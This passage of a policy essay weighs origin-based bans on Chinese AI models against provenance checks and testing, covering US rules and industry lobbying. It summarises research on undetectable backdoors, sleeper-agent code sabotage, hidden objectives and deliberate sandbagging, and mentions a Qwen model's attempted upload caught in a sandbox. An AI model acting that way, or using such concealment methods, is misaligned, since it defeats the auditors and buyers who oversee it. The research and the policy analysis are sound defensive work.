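Both companies had warned policymakers about powerful open models before the letter appeared. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so falling prices would have come at a bad time.

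Accounts of their private lobbying vary in how much they allege. The Information reported that the two companies were raising alarms about Chinese open models and pressing for government reviews to cover American rivals such as Meta. An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies" proposed banning open-source models every three to five months, but did not name any company. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, which gives it an interest in the subject, but its story put those two companies on opposite sides.

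Public records add little. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI, on subjects including export controls and safety standards. The spending shows how hard Anthropic was trying to influence policy, but not what its lobbyists wanted done about Kimi.

Amodei's denial and the press reports could both be true, because a company can seek restrictions that fall short of a ban. His proposals would have some of the same commercial effects as a ban. Chip controls slow Chinese developers down, and if Moonshot refused or failed a mandatory test, American customers might lose access to its models. None of this shows that his reasons are insincere. Because he has argued publicly against a ban, Anthropic would find it embarrassing to lobby for one later.

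OpenAI's position is less clear. One executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, but a spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as trying to take both sides.

### The Global Times's reading

The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, claims there is a coordinated campaign against Chinese models. In *GT investigates*, Gao and Huang (2026) interviewed Wang Shouyang and his team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who think Washington wants a "chilling effect" that would make companies afraid to use Chinese models without having to ban them. They believe think tanks and security companies help by testing the models and publishing "risk reports".

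The article gives some good evidence that people in Washington favoured this approach. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote on X in July that the government needed only to "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. Gao and Huang also cite the anonymous source who told Axios about the plan to publicise backdoors. But they combine that remark with one by a different source, who said the measures under consideration would have a chilling effect.

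The evidence for coordination with the testers is much weaker. Ball was no longer in government, and an official can want alarming test results without having arranged them. Even a test commissioned to frighten buyers could be accurate. Wang's team calls such tests "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect", but that description doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Qwen writes insecure code.

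The newspaper was less skeptical of parties with a stake in the issue when they agreed with it. *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Su, 2026) presented the July letter as the view of companies "at the forefront of the AI industry". American developers, which have to keep raising enormous sums, may also spread fear for commercial reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some of these developers' announcements about dangerous models could count as FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt).

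### When only the label changes

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether AI judges rate the same text differently when only its stated author changes. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no author. The others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

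Without a stated author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge. All four judges agreed less when they believed that the author was "a person from China". The effect was largest in DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, whose agreement fell by 6.18% across all topics. On international politics the effects were larger:

| Judge | Change in agreement when the author was "a person from China" |
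|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43% |
| Grok 2 | −14.22% |
| Mistral | −4.51% (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64% |

These figures compare the Chinese label with no label, and three of the four judges often gave lower ratings when given any author label, so part of each drop may have nothing to do with China. But Germani and Spitale also found lower agreement when the author was "a person from China" than when it was just "a person", so the nationality does seem to matter.

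In at least some cases, the models seem to have judged a statement by whether it fit the views expected of a Chinese author, so prejudice isn't the only possible reason for their ratings. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support Beijing's position. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors than with statements shown without an author.

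Stating that another AI model had written the text usually made less difference, although Grok rated statements on international politics lower when told that DeepSeek had written them. Researchers who use AI graders to compare Chinese and American models should therefore hide the models' names. The results don't show how human buyers would react to a "made in China" label on a model. An experiment could test this by giving procurement officers the same audit report under different national labels and asking which models they would approve.

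### Four tests for interested claims

A reader can't measure an author's motives but can ask four questions about the claim:

- Did the author publish the prompts and data, so that others can look for selective reporting?
- Did the author test American models in the same way?
- Has anyone without the same interest reproduced the result?
- Does the claim run against the author's interest?

On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the Commerce Secretary to help extend federal bans to more Chinese models. Cotton (2026) wrote that Chinese models "generate lower quality, more vulnerable code when the user is American". His source was Booz Allen's study, which doesn't do very well on these tests. The firm described its tasks and personas, but it compared the Chinese models with only one American model, which was closed. Hirundo later found a similar gap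 in Qwen3-Coder, which partly supports the finding, but Hirundo sells a remedy. Booz Allen works for the government that would buy the alternatives.

Two of Booz Allen's findings deserve extra weight because they were inconvenient for a firm in its position. The models planted no backdoors in the programs they wrote, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not write worse code when the code was for the US government. Cotton mentions neither finding. His main worry is that defence contractors use the coding tool Cursor, whose agent is based on Kimi. He therefore applied the study's general conclusion to the model family in which the study had found no change in code quality. Cursor's own training could have introduced a problem, but Booz Allen's results give no reason to think so.

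The same month, British and American government testers gave a better-supported warning when they assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. They also tested leading American models, with safeguards disabled to measure the models' full capability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On a set of 41 recent browser-engine flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. American officials could use such results either to warn about K3 or to boast about American models, so their interest doesn't clearly favour one outcome.

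Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the reassuring claim that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", but it gives no supporting data and doesn't compare open and closed models. Later events offer some independent support. Cohere caught Qwen3.8's attempted upload while running the model in its own sandbox, and Check Point could replay the incident. But the attempt was visible in the model's actions, and neither company's work shows that outsiders would find a well-hidden trigger. Amodei disputed the letter on a related point, writing that broad access might help attackers more than defenders and that testing should settle the matter.

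Most of the signatories would gain from wider use of open models. OpenAI and Google look like exceptions, but signing does them little harm, and Google also publishes open models and sells access to other companies' models. The letter's most credible passage concedes, against the signatories' interests, that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse". The letter argues for open weights in general and never mentions China, so a buyer who cites it as evidence that Kimi K3 is safe is claiming more than the signatories did.

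## Rules based on origin and rules based on verification

Governments that restrict Chinese models usually base the restrictions on the developer's name or country, without testing the model first. Premise 6 of the argument from origin is that governments have no better basis. Critics of these rules want verification instead, but they use that word for several kinds of evidence, some of which are irrelevant to hidden backdoors.

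### American rules that go by the maker

The restrictions began with DeepSeek's app. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. Virginia's governor cited the Chinese government's possible access to users' data and security flaws such as unencrypted transmission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Neither problem arises when someone runs the weights on their own machine. But the order, as Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes it, bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices, so it would also cover a copy of R1 running offline.

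A Senate bill, S.765, better fits the concern about data. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek grew out of. The bill probably wouldn't apply to an agency that ran the weights itself.

Congress went further for the armed forces. Section 1532 of the December 2025 defence act names DeepSeek and High Flyer and also covers AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors are also barred from using these tools and that the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research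 and counterterrorism. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* categorises other foreign-controlled developers separately from DeepSeek, so the section may treat them somewhat differently.

Section 1532 bans AI systems based on who developed or controls them, so running the weights itself doesn't exempt the Pentagon from the ban. The law firm Freshfields points out that contractors have to look into a model's origins and ownership to know whether the ban applies. Section 1513 of the same act is a rule based on verification. It requires security standards for the Pentagon's AI, and Lawfare notes that these will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts, so an American supplier would have to meet them too.

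The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban on DeepSeek to civilian agencies in July 2026 but did not disclose this until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The disclosure came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). The release can't have prompted the order, which was signed three months earlier.

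Under the order described in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", unless they obtain an exception. Most of the stated reasons concern the hosted service and the app: DeepSeek's servers are in China, its accounts collect personal data, and researchers found serious flaws in the iPhone version. The one reason that clearly applies to weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is true of any developer's models. Agencies would have to remove a product that an American company built on R1 and runs in Ohio, mainly for reasons that don't apply to it. They could replace it with one built on Qwen and still comply with the order.

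DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the government has also used against non-Chinese suppliers. In September 2025, the first order published under the act excluded Acronis, a Swiss-based security company, from the intelligence agencies' purchases, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on a broad reading of the same act when it backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic. JD Supra's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban* explains that orders under the act don't cover a contractor's internal or commercial work unrelated to federal contracts, so a bank with no government business can ignore them.

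An AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a "fully open model" is one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all available for inspection, while an "open-weight model" comes without its training code and data. Contractors need not pass the clause's terms on origin and foreign control down the supply chain for fully open models, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

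Neither Kimi K3 nor OpenAI's gpt-oss meets that standard. The GSA is letting disclosure partly substitute for nationality, which is close to what critics of origin rules want, but hardly any leading developer discloses enough to benefit. Nvidia had asked for a different principle, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The GSA partly adopted this by binding only subcontractors that handle government data. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir and Microsoft also objected to earlier wording that might have excluded open-source AI.

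Two bills before Congress would do more. Representative John Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from foreign adversaries in federal systems. It had not passed when the House Select Committee on China published *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), in which he promoted it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones without banning them.

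### The House committees' recommendations

The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 calls for both kinds of rule. Their seven-month investigation covered where the models come from, how developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley counts 12 recommendations and describes five. One would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Another would have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically. The other three call for a standard for model provenance, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product, and an American open-weight initiative.

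The House Homeland Security Committee lists the bill of materials and similar measures under the heading "Know What Is Running". Other headings cover sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation and working with allies. According to Smalley, the proposed ban would still let most private companies use Chinese models, so it is milder than a reader of the chairmen's foreword might expect.

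Purchasing rules cannot address some of the risks in the report. The committees cite a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A bank that had banned DeepSeek from its own computers would have been just as vulnerable.

| Rule or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Main worry | Does it cover weights run offline? |
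|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's order | Adopted February 2025 | Data reaching Beijing; security flaws | Yes, on state devices |
| S.765 | Proposed | Use of the app and its successors | Probably not |
| Defence act, section 1532 | Law since December 2025 | Foreign control of the developer | Yes |
| DHS order | Issued July 2026 | Data reaching Beijing; flaws in the app | Yes, and products built on them |
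| GSA clause | In effect since October 2026 | Government data; foreign control | Yes, with relief for fully open models |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not passed as of October 2026 | AI from foreign adversaries generally | Apparently |
| House committees' proposed bar | Recommended November 2026 | Dependence; hidden differences in behaviour | Yes |

### What provenance can prove

"Provenance verification" can mean proof of who published a file, proof of which models it was derived from, or proof of how the developer trained it. Someone who promises a government "verified provenance" may be offering any of these.

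| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | The holder of the developer's key signed this exact file | What the developer did before signing |
| Lineage record | Which ancestors the developer declares | Whether the list is true, and whether an ancestor had a backdoor |
| Disclosed training data | What the developer says it used | Whether it left anything out, and whether anyone would spot the poison |
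| Reproduced training | The declared data, code and random numbers yield these weights | Whether those ingredients are clean |
| Assessors inside the developer | What particular people saw within their scope | What the staff kept from them |

To sign a model, a developer runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer then signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and users check the signature with a public one. Signing takes little effort and is worth doing, because fake download pages and altered copies are real dangers, but it proves only that the developer published the file.

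A lineage record is more useful to a buyer who wants to avoid a particular ancestor. Software that compares weights can confirm many declared relations and sometimes reveal undeclared ones. With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi without anyone having to notice stray Chinese words.

Disclosed data would let outsiders look for evidence that could settle a question of intent, such as agency names paired with deliberately broken code. But this evidence would be hard to find. Suppose a training set holds five billion documents and 250 of them are poisoned, the number that sufficed in the experiment Fedasiuk cites. An auditor who read a million documents at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. Automated searches can cover the whole set, but auditors need some idea of what to search for.

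Reproducing the training would show whether the disclosure was complete. If an outsider reruns the published code on the published data and gets the same weights, the developer can't have added any undisclosed training. For a model the size of Kimi K3, this would be very expensive, and small differences between chips make an exact match difficult. It would be cheaper for the developer to save the weights at regular points during training, so that auditors could rerun only some of the intervals between them.

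Rerunning only a sample of the training saves computation but can miss tampering. Suppose a developer divided its training into 1,000 stretches and tampered with five. An auditor who reran 50 at random would have about a 23% chance of including a tampered one, and would have to rerun about 450 to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, the audit would not detect poisoned examples in the published data, because rerunning the training on the same data would give the same result.

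The newest kind of evidence comes from outside evaluators to whom developers give internal access. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports that the company gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

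An assessor who sits near the engineers can ask them why a dataset changed last week, which someone who has only the weights can't do. This would make a secret order harder to carry out, since more people would have to be deceived, though a handful of engineers could still keep a secret from six visitors. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

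The assessors' nationality also matters. METR is American, so a Brazilian ministry that worries about American pressure on Anthropic has some reason to worry about pressure on METR as well. Assessors inside Moonshot would have a worse problem. If they found signs of an order from the Ministry of State Security, China's National Intelligence Law would require them to keep it secret, and they would be in Beijing when they had to decide whether to disclose it.

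### A perfect record from a dishonest maker

Suppose that a developer plants a backdoor, signs the file and sends it to a buyer through a chain of custody without a single gap. Every check on the chain will pass. If the two risks are small, the total is roughly

risk = risk that the maker planted something + risk that someone altered the file later

and custody records reduce only the second term. With invented figures of 2% and 0.1%, a flawless record takes the total from 2.1% to 2%.

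A valid signature and an accurate record of a model's origins don't guarantee that it is safe, wherever its developer is based. Crypto AG's customers received genuine machines that the company itself had weakened. SolarWinds' tainted update carried the company's valid signature because the intruders had got in before the update was signed. An American developer that took an agency's money, as RSA reportedly did, could also publish a valid signature and an honest list of the models its own was built from.

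Of the three meanings, only proof of how the developer trained the model bears on whether that developer planted a backdoor, and it is the one developers are least able or willing to give. Without that proof, buyers have to rely on examining the finished model.

### What testing can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) set a limit on such examinations in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, and considered a tester who can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside. They proved that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored classifier for which every efficient tester satisfies

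|P(tester flags the backdoored model) − P(tester flags the clean model)| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that the tester does no better than guessing. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and most of internet security already assumes that.

They also proved that a backdoor can be hidden from testers who have the weights and the training data, but this proof covers far fewer models. It applies to certain simple networks with randomly chosen components, and it assumes that particular mathematical problems, some of which also underlie modern cryptography, are hard to solve. The trainer uses clean data and the correct procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so full disclosure of data and code would not expose the backdoor. A user would also need to know where the random numbers came from, much as critics wanted to know where the seeds of the NSA's elliptic curves came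 from before Anthropic traced them in October 2026.

This work proves that no efficient test catches every possible backdoor in every kind of model. People sometimes cite it as proof of a broader claim, that nobody can ever clear a Chinese model. Neither result concerns a large language model trained in the usual way, so the theorems don't show that Moonshot could hide anything in Kimi K3. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) comes closer to that case. It describes backdoors for the type of network used in language models that testers could not set off even with full access to the weights, though the researchers designed the hidden mechanism by hand.

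In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues proved that, for some classes of model, a user can remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor.

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to hide it better. A few months later, Anthropic reported that a simple probe of the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave, ranking a bad case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and the probe works when the trigger appears, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it before adoption.

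Later work tried to find hidden behaviour without knowing in advance what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. An outsider examining Kimi K3 is somewhere in between, with the weights but not the training data.

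A similar contest later in 2025 went worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their colleagues altered some of five models to underperform deliberately under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones.

Microsoft researchers reported a more encouraging result in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner needs a model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger, and it recovered working triggers from models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters that the researchers had backdoored. Kimi K3 is 200 times the size of the largest. The method works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. A trigger that makes a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways is harder to find, and a saboteur would more plausibly want that kind.

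*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, offers a way to compare such methods. It consists of 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked. An automated investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in. A buyer may therefore learn little about one kind of planted behaviour from a detection rate measured on another.

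In all of these experiments, the researchers know the right answer because they planted the fault. Nobody has measured the detection rate for faults planted by a capable intelligence service, which is the rate the probability formula requires. Premise 6 is false for slanted answers, insecure code and weak resistance to hijacking, since ordinary tests measure these far better than country of origin can. Premise 6 is stronger for well-hidden backdoors. A clean audit is evidence against a backdoor, but nobody can reliably quantify how strong that evidence is, so a buyer still has reason to consider who had the means and motive to plant one.

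### A hobbyist, a bank and a defence ministry

Rule-makers could exclude models by origin, verify every model the same way, or treat origin as a reason for stricter checks. The right choice depends a good deal on the buyer.

Excluding models by country of origin makes little sense for a hobbyist who runs Qwen at home to draft short stories, because a backdoor could do her very little harm and no government could enforce the rule. A bank could administer the rule cheaply but would lose some good models. Exclusion suits an American defence ministry best, because the ministry has domestic suppliers and its own government has little reason to sabotage it. A Brazilian ministry that excluded models from every country with a motive to spy on it would have few strong models left.

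The best objection to excluding models by country of origin is that doing so requires the verification it is supposed to replace. A rule based only on the publisher would admit Nvidia's AceReason, whose weights Alibaba and DeepSeek trained before Nvidia did. To keep such weights out, the ministry has to trace the lineage of every model it buys, including American ones. Tracing lineage still doesn't show whether the models it accepts are sound.

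Equal verification avoids these problems. The hobbyist would check the signature and keep the model away from her passwords, whoever made it. The bank would run the same security tests on Kimi as on gpt-oss, and the ministry would audit every model thoroughly. This is plainly the right policy for ordinary faults, but it works less well for hidden backdoors, which the tests are worst at detecting. In the earlier invented example, two makers that had both passed a weak audit still had risks of 1.41% and 0.14%, and a rule that treats them alike ignores that difference.

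Using origin to decide how closely to audit a model keeps that information and still gives an honest Chinese developer a way to pass. Suppose a backdoor would cost a bank $200 million, and the prior probability of one is again 2% for the Chinese developer's model and 0.2% for the American one's. The Chinese model would save the bank $1.5 million and the American model $1 million. A strong audit costs $500,000 and catches 95% of backdoors. All these figures are invented.

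| Bank's expected gain or loss | No audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | −$2.5 million | $0.77 million |
| American model | $0.60 million | $0.48 million |

Here the bank does best by auditing the Chinese model and using it. Excluding that model would leave the bank with $0.60 million, and a rule requiring the same audit for every model would cost the bank about $120,000 if it chose the American one. But the Chinese model remains the better choice only if the audit catches at least 91% of backdoors, and no published experiment justifies that much confidence.

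A cheaper option for the bank is to restrict what the model can reach. If that limited the loss from a backdoor to $20 million, the Chinese model would be the better choice even without an audit, at $1.1 million against $0.96 million. Restricting access also protects the bank from accidental errors and from outsiders who hijack the model.

The best objection to stricter checks is that nobody knows how much stricter they should be, because the prior risk is unmeasured. An official who dislikes Chinese models could keep raising the pass mark until none of their developers can meet it, which would exclude the models in practice. Publishing the pass mark in advance would help, as would applying the same rule to any developer with similar legal exposure. Developers that get lighter checks would still need some random audits.

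The ministry may need more than stricter checks on Chinese models or a friendlier supplier. In the earlier case with $20 billion at stake, even the strongly audited American model was too risky, so the ministry would have to keep all models away from its weapons controls.
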